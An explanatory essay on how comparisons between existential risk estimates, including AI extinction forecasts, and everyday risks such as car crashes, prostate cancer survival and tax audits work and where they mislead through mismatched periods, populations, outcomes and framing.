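# Comparing existential risk with everyday risks: how the comparisons work and where they mislead

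## What a risk comparison says, and how existential risk came to need one

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Few people have a feel for how large such a risk is, so writers often set it beside a more familiar danger. A *risk comparison* is a statement that sets the probability of one harm beside that of another, to convey its size, to rank it or to argue about what to do.

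In *What's the Worst That Could Happen?*, a book on catastrophes and populist politics, the economist and Australian member of parliament Andrew Leigh (2021) assumes a one in six chance that some catastrophe will wipe out humanity in the coming century. He concludes that a typical Australian is therefore fifteen times more likely to die in a species-ending catastrophe than in a car crash. The catastrophe is the *target risk*, the unfamiliar risk being explained, and the car crash is the *yardstick*, the familiar risk used to explain it. Dividing one in six by the ratio, fifteen, gives the yardstick's probability, which is one in ninety, or about 1.1%. The publisher's text for the paperback (Leigh, 2024) applies the same one in six and the same fifteen to a typical US resident, although the two countries have quite different road death tolls. It adds that the catastrophe is thirty-one times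 more likely than murder.

The two probabilities have different origins. Statisticians count road deaths, so the crash figure rests on a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in a counted group over a stated period. There are no past extinctions of humanity to count, so the one in six is a *credence*, a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. It comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who published it in *The Precipice* in 2020. Leigh credits him in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The ratio of the two figures has a clear meaning for someone who shares Ord's belief, though one may doubt that a credence and a base rate belong in the same fraction.

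Ord's figure is his estimate of the chance of an *existential catastrophe*, which covers both *extinction*, the death of all humans, and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects that some people may survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery. Leigh's article describes it instead as the chance of a "species-ending event", and a review of the book from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, gives one in six as the odds of human extinction. The paperback's text has "a catastrophic event", which could mean almost anything. A reader who takes one in six as the chance of extinction will think Ord considers extinction more likely than he does.

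### Time windows and compounding

A probability of this kind means little without its *time window*, the period it covers. Ord's estimate covers a century, while a figure for car crashes may cover a year or a lifetime.

To get from one window to another, let p be the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened already. The chance of getting through that year is 1 - p. Suppose that p is the same every year, and that the years are independent, so that surviving one of them makes no difference to the chances in the next. Then the chance of getting through n years is (1 - p)^n, and the chance that the event happens at some point in those years is

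1 - (1 - p)^n

A risk of 0.1% a year therefore becomes 1 - 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, over a century. Adding up the hundred yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high, and the error grows with the size of the risk. The same formula converts a risk of one in six per century to about 0.18% a year, or one in 550.

In a Lowy Institute article, Leigh compounds the risk over a longer period, likening Ord's estimate to a game of Russian roulette once a century. Leigh warns that another thousand years of this would leave a five in six chance that humans never reach the year 3000. The arithmetic is right, since a one in six risk in each of ten centuries comes to 1 - (5/6)^10, or about 84%. The assumption that the risk stays constant, as it does with each spin of a revolver, is harder to accept, because Ord's estimate is for the coming century in particular. Ord thinks such a dangerous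 period cannot last long, since humanity will either reduce the risk or succumb to it.

Independence can also fail because the true risk is uncertain. Suppose someone arrives at one in six by averaging two possibilities she considers equally likely, that the risk is one in three every century and that it is zero. Over ten centuries, the chance of catastrophe is 98% in the first case and zero in the second, so her estimate should be about 49%, well below the 84% that independence would give. Each century of survival would be evidence that the risk is zero. By contrast, a Russian roulette player learns nothing about the odds by surviving a round, because she already knows how many bullets are in the gun.

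### Size, rank and acceptability

Leigh's comparison conveys the size of the risk, because drivers have some sense of how much a crash worries them, and fifteen times that is a lot. But whoever makes such a comparison chooses the yardstick, and that choice can make the same number look large or small. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who describes himself as far too uncertain to defend any particular position on AI risk, points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation, which is 0.1% of everyone alive. Someone who wanted 0.1% to look negligible could reply, also correctly, that it is roughly the chance of tossing ten heads in a row.

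Other comparisons rank risks. The text for Leigh's paperback ranks catastrophe above car crashes and murder. If the list included heart disease, which accounts for roughly one American death in five, catastrophe would drop to second place at the same one in six. A ranking doesn't need numbers. Yann LeCun, the AI researcher who founded AMI Labs, regards any estimate of doom from AI as a wild guess but considers it "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. That comparison makes the risk from AI look small only to readers who already think nuclear war is improbable.

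Other comparisons argue that a risk is, or is not, acceptable. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* observes that almost nobody would tolerate a 10% chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Yet a patient may sensibly agree to an operation that kills one patient in ten if the disease kills more. The probability is the same in both cases, but it doesn't show what people get in return for taking the risk or what happens to them if they refuse, and those differ.

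These uses are easy to confuse. Someone can accept a claim about the size of a risk, such as that a catastrophe is fifteen times more likely than a fatal crash, without accepting any claim about policy, such as that governments should spend fifteen times as much on preventing it.

### September 2026

For years, writers like Ord and Leigh needed such comparisons most, because they wrote for the general public. AI researchers exchanged bare percentages among themselves, called p(doom), short for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. They never agreed on what counts as doom. According to Axios, some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

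The percentages reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had worked for three years on training models there and at its rival OpenAI. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts, which say that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, then publicly backed him, writing, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

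Hubinger's claim was narrower than some of the headlines. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* that he considered current risks low, and his 10% concerned a future without proper safeguards. Soon afterwards, Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Christiano wrote that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment,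 he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support Hubinger's estimate, which is true in the sense that it is not a base rate. But the article, which was trying to play down the danger, also restates the estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, when Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. At a constant yearly risk, 10% by 2036 is about 1% a year, while 10% by the end of 2030 is about 2.4% a year, so the error more than doubles the yearly risk. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, instead questioned whether the ritual exchange of such estimates is a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI.

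Part of the trouble was that insiders and outsiders understood the same percentage differently. Axios suggests that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. People outside took it as a safety warning. Comparing 10% with a familiar risk can show the public how large it is, but not whether the speaker meant to express uncertainty or give a warning.

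### The estimates in circulation

Hubinger's figure is far from the highest. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%. Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, between 10% and 25% for a catastrophic outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gives 10% to 20% and adds that anyone who offers such a number is reporting a gut feeling.

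Groups of people have given estimates too. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Most people who attend such a summit already think the risk is serious, so their median doesn't represent the views of experts at large. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran a tournament for subject experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. It published the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The institute also polls a standing panel of AI experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's most recent survey on catastrophe, from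 May and June 2026. Harford reports on a project in which the forecasters are AI systems.

| Who | Outcome | Window | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe, any cause | Next hundred years | 1 in 6 (17%) |
| Tournament experts, 2022 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 6% (median) |
| Superforecasters, same tournament | Extinction, any cause | By 2100 | 1% (median) |
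| Participants concerned about AI, 2023 (Rosenberg and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 20% (median) |
| Participants sceptical of AI risk, same project | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2100 | 0.12% (median) |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| AI experts, mid-2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
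| AI forecasters, 2026 (Harford) | AI kills about a billion people | By 2050 | Under 5% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Extinction from AI | Within a decade | Over 10% |

Several of these gaps are wider or narrower than they look because the estimates cover different outcomes. The summit attendees' 25% includes disempowerment, a permanent loss of control over the future that people might survive. One attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. The tournament defined catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The experts' median estimates were 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, and the superforecasters' were 9% and 1%.

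The same point makes Hubinger's disagreement with the expert panel larger. Extinction would also kill a tenth of humanity, so it can't be more likely than the milder outcome the panel considered. Assuming rapid AI progress, the panel's median estimate for that milder outcome is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Interpolating gives a little over 2% by 2036, the year by which Hubinger gives more than a 10% chance of everyone's death. The panel's figures also fit poorly with a constant yearly risk. They imply about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about half that afterwards, so extending the earlier rate to 2100 would exceed the panel's estimate.

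Because these estimates are so far apart, the choice of existential risk estimate can matter more than the choice of everyday risk to compare it with. Leigh's implied chance of a fatal car crash is one in ninety. If we ignore the differences in outcome and time period, the summit attendees' median makes the catastrophe about twenty-two times likelier than the crash. The crash is slightly likelier than extinction on the superforecasters' median, and about nine times likelier than the catastrophe on the AI sceptics' median.

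## Two familiar yardsticks: prostate cancer survival and tax audit rates

The car crash figure in Leigh's comparison seems the more reliable of the two because it is based on a count, but a counted figure holds only for a particular group of people, period and definition of the event. People often remember the figure without those conditions.

Leigh's yardsticks include old age as well as car crashes and murder. He told the physicist Sean Carroll on the podcast *Mindscape* that one in six is about the chance that a 90-year-old will die within a year. Neither the interview nor the publisher's text for his book mentions prostate cancer or tax audits. The website Likelier, which collects the odds of various misfortunes, comes closer because it lists an audit by the IRS, the US tax authority, in the same catalogue as the collapse of democracy. Comparing extinction with prostate cancer survival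 or tax audit rates is therefore mostly hypothetical, but both are good illustrations because the official figures are easy to find and misread.

### What "98% survive" means

The five-year relative survival rate for prostate cancer in the US is 98.2%, according to AACR's *Prostate Cancer*, a page from the American Association for Cancer Research. It sounds as if 98 in 100 patients are alive five years after their diagnosis. The real number is lower, because *relative survival* compares patients with similar people who don't have the disease. An archived edition of *Statistics at a Glance*, the US National Cancer Institute's fact sheet on prostate cancer, describes the comparison group as people of the same age, race and sex without a cancer diagnosis. As a formula,

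relative survival = (share of patients alive after five years) / (share of similar people without the disease alive after five years)

Suppose that 850 out of 1,000 men in their seventies without prostate cancer would live another five years, compared with 833 out of 1,000 men of the same age who have it. Relative survival is 833/850, or 98%, although 167 of the patients have died. Dividing by 850 adjusts for deaths from heart disease, strokes and other causes, so the result reflects only the extra deaths among patients. Relative survival is useful for measuring how dangerous prostate cancer is, but a patient who wants to know his chance of being alive in five years needs the overall survival rate, which is 83% in this example.

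The 98.2% is also an average over very different patients. The current edition of the National Cancer Institute's *Statistics at a Glance* gives a relative survival of 100% for cancers that haven't spread beyond the prostate (69% of cases) and for those that have spread only to nearby lymph nodes (14%). Relative survival is 40.1% for cancers that have reached distant parts of the body (9%) and 94.1% for those whose stage is unknown (8%). A patient with a distant cancer who relies on the overall rate would greatly overestimate their chance of survival.

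Weighting these four rates by their shares of cases gives about 94%, not 98%. The most likely explanation for the gap is that men with early cancers live longer than comparable men, perhaps because men who get screened also look after their health in other ways. Their relative survival would then exceed 100%. If the institute caps the published rate for each stage at 100% but includes the excess in the overall rate, the two figures are consistent. A relative survival of 100% means that, as a group, these patients are no less likely than other men to survive five years. Some of them may still die of prostate cancer.

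Five years is a short time for a disease that often grows slowly. According to the American Cancer Society's *Key Statistics for Prostate Cancer*, about 1 in 8 American men will be diagnosed with prostate cancer in their lives, and about 1 in 49 will die of it. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 8/49, or 16%, so roughly one in six men who are diagnosed eventually die of the disease. This is approximate because lifetime figures assume that a man will face today's rates at every age.

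That is almost exactly Ord's estimate. Someone who accepts his estimate could say that an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about as likely as a man newly diagnosed with prostate cancer dying of the disease. Someone else could take the 1.8% left over from the 98.2% survival rate as the chance of dying of prostate cancer, and say that the catastrophe is nine times as likely. Both comparisons use official statistics, but the second compares the chance of dying of cancer within five years with the chance of a catastrophe within a hundred.

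The lifetime chance of dying of prostate cancer among all American men is 1 in 49, which is also about 2%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 1.8%, which covers only patients, and only their first five years after diagnosis.

### Giuliani's comparison

Survival rates also depend on how doctors find the disease. In a 2007 campaign advertisement, Rudy Giuliani, a former mayor of New York who was running for president, said that his chance of surviving prostate cancer was 82% in the United States but would have been only 44% in England "under socialized medicine". In *Knowing Your Chances*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues call Giuliani's use of these figures "a big mistake". About 26 in every 100,000 American men were dying of prostate cancer each year, compared with about 27 British men. If American patients had been almost twice as likely to survive, and the disease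 had been equally common in both countries, the American death rate should have been far lower than the British rate.

Gigerenzer and colleagues give two reasons why survival rates could differ so much while death rates didn't. The first is *lead-time bias*. Survival is measured from diagnosis, so an earlier diagnosis lengthens it even if the patient dies at the same age. If a group of British men were diagnosed at 67, after going to the doctor with symptoms, and died at 70, their five-year survival would be 0%. If the same men lived in the US, had their cancer detected by a PSA blood test at 60, and still died at 70, their five-year survival would be 100%, although they lived no longer.

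The second reason is *overdiagnosis*, the detection of cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Suppose 1,000 men have progressive cancer and 440 are alive after five years, a survival rate of 44%. In another population, screening finds 1,000 progressive cancers with the same outcomes, plus 2,000 harmless ones. All the men with harmless cancers are alive five years later, so the survival rate is (440 + 2,000)/3,000, or 81%. In both populations, 560 men have died. The two rates are close to Giuliani's, so overdiagnosis alone could produce a gap as large as the one he described.

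Overdiagnosis also lowers the one-in-six figure above, because the denominator includes men with harmless cancers. If American doctors stopped finding those cancers, a larger share of patients would die of the disease, even though the number of deaths would be the same. The 1-in-49 figure would not change, because it covers all men.

Giuliani's 44% may not have been a survival rate. Gigerenzer and colleagues trace it to data from 2000, when 49 in every 100,000 British men were diagnosed and, they write, 28 of those men died within five years. But 28 is suspiciously close to the 27 in 100,000 who died of prostate cancer in Britain each year. If the 28 was the yearly death rate, most of those deaths were among men diagnosed in earlier years, and subtracting deaths from diagnoses is a poor way to measure survival. The same subtraction with the American Cancer Society's estimates for 2026, about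 333,830 new cases and 36,320 deaths, would give a "survival rate" of 89% instead of 98.2%. Gigerenzer and colleagues also quote later five-year survival rates of 98% for the US and 71% for Britain, a much smaller gap than Giuliani's.

Similar death rates don't prove that the two countries treated patients equally well. If more American men had been developing dangerous cancers, a similar death rate would have been evidence that American care was better. But survival rates couldn't have shown which country's care was better either, because American doctors were screening so many more men.

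The same problem affects comparisons over time within one country. These are National Cancer Institute figures for American men, with the rates of new cases and deaths adjusted for age:

| Year | New cases per 100,000 men | Deaths per 100,000 men | Five-year relative survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 95 | 31 | 68% |
| 1986 | 117 | 35 | 78% |
| 1993 | 196 | 40 | 96% |
| 2018 | 119 | 20 | 99% |

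Between 1975 and 1993, relative survival for prostate cancer rose by 28 percentage points, but the death rate also rose by more than a quarter. PSA screening spread in the late 1980s, and the number of new cases rose sharply. Between 1993 and 2018, the death rate halved while survival rose by only three points. Someone who followed only the survival rate would have thought most of the progress came before 1993.

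Screening may still be useful. The American Cancer Society thinks the fall in the death rate since 1993 is most likely due to earlier detection and better treatment. But survival rates would have risen whether or not screening saved anyone. *Five year survival rates can mislead* (Gigerenzer and Wegwarth, 2013) cites an analysis of the 20 most common solid tumours over about fifty years, which found no correlation between changes in survival and changes in mortality.

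Doctors make this mistake too. Gigerenzer and Wegwarth report a study of 65 German specialists in internal medicine, of whom two could explain lead-time bias and none could explain overdiagnosis. Three of the doctors judged screening effective when the researchers presented its benefit as death rates, while 51 did when the same benefit was presented as survival rates. This was a convenience sample, so the exact proportions may not hold for German doctors in general. But in a random national sample of 412 American primary care physicians, 76% said that better five-year survival among patients whose cancers were found by screening proves that screening saves lives.

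A comparison with prostate cancer therefore depends heavily on the year of the survival figure. In 1975 relative survival was 68%, so Ord's one in six would have been about half of the remaining 32%. Today relative survival is 98.2%, and one in six is about nine times the remaining 1.8%. Over those years the yearly death rate from prostate cancer fell by about 40%, which is a real improvement but far smaller than the eighteenfold change in the comparison.

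### Surviving and dying

A writer who has a figure for a well-defined group over a well-defined period still has to choose whether to give the share who survive or the share who die. The two carry the same information, but people respond to them differently.

McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues ran the classic experiment, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1982 as *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*. They asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery offered better long-term survival, but some patients died during or soon after it. Everyone saw the results of the two treatments both as the cumulative chances of each outcome over time and as life expectancy. Some groups read about the chance of living and others about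 the chance of dying. The researchers told only some groups which treatment was which.

In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive when the figures gave the chance of living rather than dying. *Puzzle*, a retelling on the website Statistics.com, gives the physicians' numbers. The physicians presumably knew that a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate are the same thing, but 84% chose surgery when they read that 90% of patients survive the first month after it, and only 50% did when they read that 10% die in the first month.

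A plausible explanation is that the wording changes which difference people notice. If hardly anyone dies in the first month of radiation, people comparing death rates see roughly 0% against 10%, which looks like the difference between safety and danger, while people comparing survival rates see roughly 100% against 90%, which both look high.

The experiment also found that surgery was more attractive when people knew which treatment it was, and when they saw life expectancies instead of cumulative probabilities. Someone could have good reasons for responding to either of those. They may know things about surgery that the figures leave out, and an average length of life is different information from the chance of being alive on a certain date. But the chance of living and the chance of dying give the same information, so people have no such reason to respond differently to them, which is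 why that result became famous.

McNeil and colleagues measured choices between two treatments, not beliefs about how likely death was, so their results don't show that people who read "2% die" think the risk is larger than people who read "98% survive" do. The experiment also didn't ask anyone to compare a disease with an existential catastrophe. Still, wording affected physicians' choice of treatment, so it probably affects other people's judgments too. Ord's estimate can be stated as a five in six chance that humanity gets through the next hundred years without an existential catastrophe, which sounds much less alarming than a comparison with Russian roulette. A comparison is most slanted when it mixes the two forms, for example by saying that 98% of patients survive prostate cancer while humanity has a one in six chance of catastrophe.

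### How many returns the IRS audits

A tax audit seems a simpler yardstick, because there is no disease to detect and the tax authority knows exactly how many audits it has done. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to *Compliance presence*, a section of its annual Data Book. The agency counts almost 162.8 million individual income tax returns in a summary of the same Data Book. Dividing the audits by the returns gives 0.31%, but this is an upper limit for individuals, because the total includes audits of companies and other organisations.

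For fiscal 2024, Likelier gives about 444,000 audits of individuals out of 161 million returns, or 0.28%. That fits with the 505,514 audits of all kinds that the IRS (2025) reported closing that year. If individuals made up the same share of audits in 2025 as in 2024, their audit rate was about 0.27%.

These rates measure how much audit work the IRS finished in a year. A taxpayer is more likely to wonder whether the IRS will ever audit the return she has just filed, which these rates don't measure. According to Sam Brotman's *IRS Audit Statistics 2026*, a law firm's reading of the Data Book, the IRS had examined 0.36% of individual returns for tax years 2015 to 2023 by the end of fiscal 2025. That share can still rise because the IRS still has time to examine the most recent returns.

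The number of audits the IRS starts is a better guide to where the audit rate is going than the number it closes. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, reports inspector general figures showing that the IRS started about 387,000 audits of individuals in fiscal 2024 and about 307,000 in 2025. The article gives the fall as 30%, but its own counts show a fall of 21%. The 2025 figure is about 0.19% of the individual returns filed that year. Since the IRS is starting fewer audits, it will probably close fewer as well.

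The audit rate also depends on what counts as an audit. In fiscal 2025 the IRS closed 987,460 cases in which a computer had found that a return didn't match what employers, banks and others had reported. The agency doesn't call these audits, but someone who gets a demand for more tax might. Including them would roughly triple the rate, to about 0.9%.

The rate varies even more with income. For tax year 2021, the most recent for which the normal time limit on audits has passed, the IRS had examined 0.9% of individual returns with incomes between $1 million and $5 million, 3.9% of those between $5 million and $10 million, and 6.6% of those above $10 million. People with incomes under $25,000 are also audited more often than people in the middle, because the IRS sends many letters to people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. Likelier, citing the Government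 Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, puts the rate for this lowest group at 0.3% to 0.4%.

Finally, the audit rate fell from about 1.1% in 2010 to roughly 0.4% by 2019, according to Likelier, which attributes much of the decline to the loss of staff. Someone still using the 2010 rate in 2019 would have guessed almost three times the actual figure.

These differences matter as soon as the audit rate becomes a yardstick. Here is how Ord's one in six compares with each version of it:

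| Version of the audit rate | Rate | One in six is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of individuals started, fiscal 2025 | 0.19% | 88 |
| Audits of individuals closed, fiscal 2024 | 0.28% | 60 |
| Individual returns examined so far, tax years 2015–2023 | 0.36% | 46 |
| Audits and mismatch cases closed, fiscal 2025 | 0.9% | 18 |
| Individual returns examined, 2010 | 1.1% | 15 |
| Returns with incomes of $10 million or more, tax year 2021 | 6.6% | 2.5 |

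If a writer says only that the catastrophe is "sixty times as likely as a tax audit," readers have to supply the audit rate themselves, and few people have reason to know it. A reader who thinks the IRS audits one return in twenty would calculate a 300% chance of catastrophe.

### One in six and fifty tax returns

The factor of sixty has a more basic problem, which is that it sets a century of existential risk against a single tax return. Most people file many returns. If someone files 50 of them, each with a 0.28% chance of an audit, and the years are independent, then by the compounding formula her chance of at least one audit is

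1 - (1 - 0.0028)^50 = 13%

So a writer could also say that an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is only slightly more likely than at least one audit over a working life. Or she could compare annual risks. One in six per century is about 0.18% a year if the risk is constant, which makes the catastrophe about two-thirds as likely as an audit. All three comparisons use the same audit rate and Ord's estimate, and their arithmetic is right. But the catastrophe is sixty times as likely as an audit in the first, about 1.3 times as likely in the second, and less likely in the third.

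The 13% figure holds only if the years are independent, and they aren't. The IRS chooses some returns at random, but it finds others by computerised screening, and whatever attracts attention to a return is often there again the following year. Someone who owns a complicated business will probably still own it next year, and someone who claims a tax credit this year may well qualify again. An examiner who finds a mistake also has a reason to look for the same mistake in other years' returns.

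Suppose, for example, that one filer in ten has a 1.9% chance of an audit every year and the other nine have a 0.1% chance. The average is still 0.28%. Over 50 returns, the chance of at least one audit is 62% for people in the first group and 5% for people in the second, or a little under 11% on average. That is lower than the 13% it would be if everyone had a 0.28% chance each year, because more of the audits fall on people who have already had one. The average changes only modestly, but neither group is close to it. Likelier calculates a lifetime chance of 15% from 59 years of filing at 0.28%, but calls this figure "naive" because the true one depends heavily on a person's income and how complex their returns are.

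The calculation also assumes that the audit rate will stay at 0.28% for half a century, although it fell by three quarters between 2010 and 2024. At the 2010 rate, someone filing 50 returns would have a 42% chance of at least one audit. At the 6.6% rate that applied to the highest incomes in 2021, the chance would be 97%. Telling readers that humanity's chance of catastrophe is about the same as their own chance of ever being audited would probably give a retired teacher too high an idea of her audit risk and a hedge fund manager far too low an idea of his.

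## Matching the period, the people and the outcome

Saying that one risk is fifteen times another means little unless both probabilities cover the same period, people and outcome. They also need the same *conditioning*, meaning that they rest on the same assumptions. If they differ in any of these ways, the ratio can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, even if both probabilities are right.

Periods are easy to mix up because the same table often gives risks for several. *Odds of Dying*, a list of causes of death from the National Safety Council, an American non-profit, puts the odds of dying of an accidental opioid overdose at 1 in 6,657 for 2024 and 1 in 84 over a lifetime. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts existential risk this century at one in six, which is about 1,100 times the yearly risk of dying of such an overdose but only 14 times the lifetime risk.

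Those odds are also averages over the whole US population. The National Safety Council warns that a person's own odds depend on things like where they live and what work they do. Someone who never takes opioids has almost no chance of an accidental overdose. If she hears that an existential catastrophe is fourteen times as likely as an overdose, and multiplies her own risk by fourteen, she will conclude that there is almost no chance of a catastrophe.

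A disaster can cause mass death without being an existential catastrophe. In a Future of Life Institute interview about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord says that the Black Death may have killed one in ten people worldwide. But he doesn't think it posed an existential risk, because civilisation didn't collapse even in Europe, where something like a third of people died. A writer who gave the chance of another plague on that scale as the chance of an existential catastrophe would vastly exaggerate the existential risk.

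A mismatch is harder to spot when one probability assumes that some other event has already happened. Ord puts the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would lead to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union at between 10% and 50%. He complains that people tend to treat this as the chance that humanity or civilisation would have ended, without multiplying it by the chance that such a war would have caused that. If the chance of war was 30%, and a war would have had a 10% chance of ending humanity, then the crisis had a 3% chance of ending humanity. Comparing that 10% chance of extinction with the chance of a fatal car crash would assume that the war had already started.

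### Testing "fifteen times"

Leigh's claim that people are fifteen times more likely to die in a catastrophe than in a car crash implies a 1 in 90 chance of a fatal crash, which is close to published figures for an American lifetime. Gibson's *Lifetime Odds of Dying in a Car Crash at 1 in 102* takes its figure from the National Safety Council, and Statista's *The lifetime odds of dying from selected causes* gives the council's figure for 2022 as 1 in 93. So Leigh seems to have compared existential risk over a century with the risk of a fatal car crash over a lifetime.

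A lifetime is shorter than a century, but not by enough to matter much. If the risk is the same every year, the chance that a catastrophe happens during a 78-year life is

1 - (5/6)^(78/100) = 13%

which is about twelve times 1 in 90. Correcting the period therefore reduces Leigh's fifteen only to twelve.

The risk may not be the same every year. If all of it fell in the next fifty years, a child born today who lived to 78 would face the full one in six, and the ratio of fifteen would be right. If it all fell in the fifty years after that, the same child would live through 28 of those years and face a risk of just under 10%, about nine times the risk of a crash. In that case, someone who is fifty today and lives to eighty would face none of it.

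The crash figure also depends on how it is calculated. *Are the Odds Ever in Your Favor?*, an article on the website Cars.com, compares the 33,804 Americans who died on the roads in 2013 with the nearly 2.6 million who died of any cause, and gets odds of 1 in 77. The National Safety Council would instead multiply the yearly risk by life expectancy. With the article's own death rate of 10.7 per 100,000 and life expectancy of 78.8 years, that method gives 1 in 119. The results differ because the US population has been growing. A growing population has relatively few old people, and so relatively few deaths, which makes road deaths a larger share of the total. The 13% is therefore either ten or sixteen times the chance of a fatal crash.

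Leigh applied his ratio of fifteen to "the typical Australian", but the ratio for Australians should be much higher, because Australia has about 5 road deaths per 100,000 people a year, less than half the American rate. Over a lifetime that comes to roughly 1 in 240, so an Australian who accepts Ord's estimate should think a catastrophe more than thirty times as likely as dying in a crash.

The most serious problem is the outcome. Leigh's claim is about dying, but people would survive some of the catastrophes that Ord's estimate covers, including "dystopian possibilities" in which humanity gets stuck in a terrible state. Leigh was still treating the estimate as a chance of extinction in May 2026, in a lecture on the economics of human extinction. In the Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), he defines extinction as "No survivors, no recovery, no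 second act" and then gives Ord's one in six as the odds of "such a catastrophe", though he describes the estimate correctly later in the lecture.

How much this matters depends on what share of existential catastrophes would kill the person making the comparison. Call that share d. She is about 12 × d times as likely to die in an existential catastrophe as in a car crash, so if d is one half, she is six times as likely. The two risks are equal only when d is one in twelve, or about 8%. Someone who accepts Ord's estimate can therefore be fairly confident that she is more likely to die in a catastrophe than in a car crash, but she has no good reason to say fifteen times as likely.

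There is also an error in the other direction, because a catastrophe can kill billions of people without being existential. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war could starve billions, but he guessed in the Future of Life Institute interview that humanity would survive one. His one in six therefore leaves out most of the risk of dying in a nuclear war, although that risk is part of the chance of dying in a catastrophe. That chance could be higher or lower than 13%, and we can't tell which from Ord's estimate.

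### Dying young

The blog post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* (AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, 2022) avoids some of these problems by using the same person and the same thirty years for both risks. Its author, a 23-year-old man living in the UK, wanted to show that existential risk ("x-risk") from AI matters to people alive today, and not only to *longtermists*, who give great weight to future generations. He defined dying young as dying within thirty years, by the age of 53.

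He needed three inputs. The first was the researcher Ajeya Cotra's published probability, for each future year, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, would arrive. The second was the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, which the author took as 7.9% if AGI arrives. The third was the chance that a man of each age dies within a year, taken from British actuarial tables.

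Multiplying Cotra's probabilities by 7.9% and adding them up to 2052 gave a 3.7% chance of death from AI. That implies about a 47% chance of AGI by then. The actuarial tables gave a 5.3% chance of death from everything else, which the author called natural causes although it includes accidents. AI's share of the total was therefore

3.7 / (3.7 + 5.3) = 41%

The 41% is the chance that AI is the cause if he dies within thirty years. It is easy to confuse with his overall chance of dying from AI in that period, which is only 3.7% because he has about a 91% chance of surviving. A 41% share doesn't by itself make AI the most likely cause, since another cause could have a larger one. To rule that out, the author argued that no other single cause accounts for more than a quarter of deaths. A quarter of his 5.3% chance of dying from something else is 1.3%, well below the 3.7% for AI.

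Like Leigh, he treated an existential catastrophe as certain death, although Carlsmith's estimate is about humanity losing power to AI, which people could survive. He also left out nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters that might kill him without being existential.

In the comments, a user called nostalgebraist pointed out an error in the spreadsheet. Causes of death are *competing risks*: someone who dies of one can't later die of another. The author had allowed for this within the ordinary causes, but not when he added up the deaths from AI. A man who died in a car crash in 2030 could therefore die again, from AI, in 2040. The correct chance of dying from AI in a given year is

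(chance of being alive at the start of that year) × (chance that AI kills him that year if he is alive)

and the same goes for every other cause.

nostalgebraist found that the correction made little difference, and AISafetyIsNotLongtermist agreed. It is small because so few men die between 23 and 53. Even if we removed 5.3% of the deaths from AI, which is more than the correction requires, the chance of dying from AI would still be 3.5%, and its share of deaths about 40%.

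The correction matters more over a whole lifetime. The author noted that as the horizon lengthens, a man's chance of a natural death goes to 100% while his chance of death from AI goes to 7.9%. These figures can't both be right, because they add up to 107.9%. If he has a 7.9% chance of dying from AI, he can have at most a 92.1% chance of dying from anything else.
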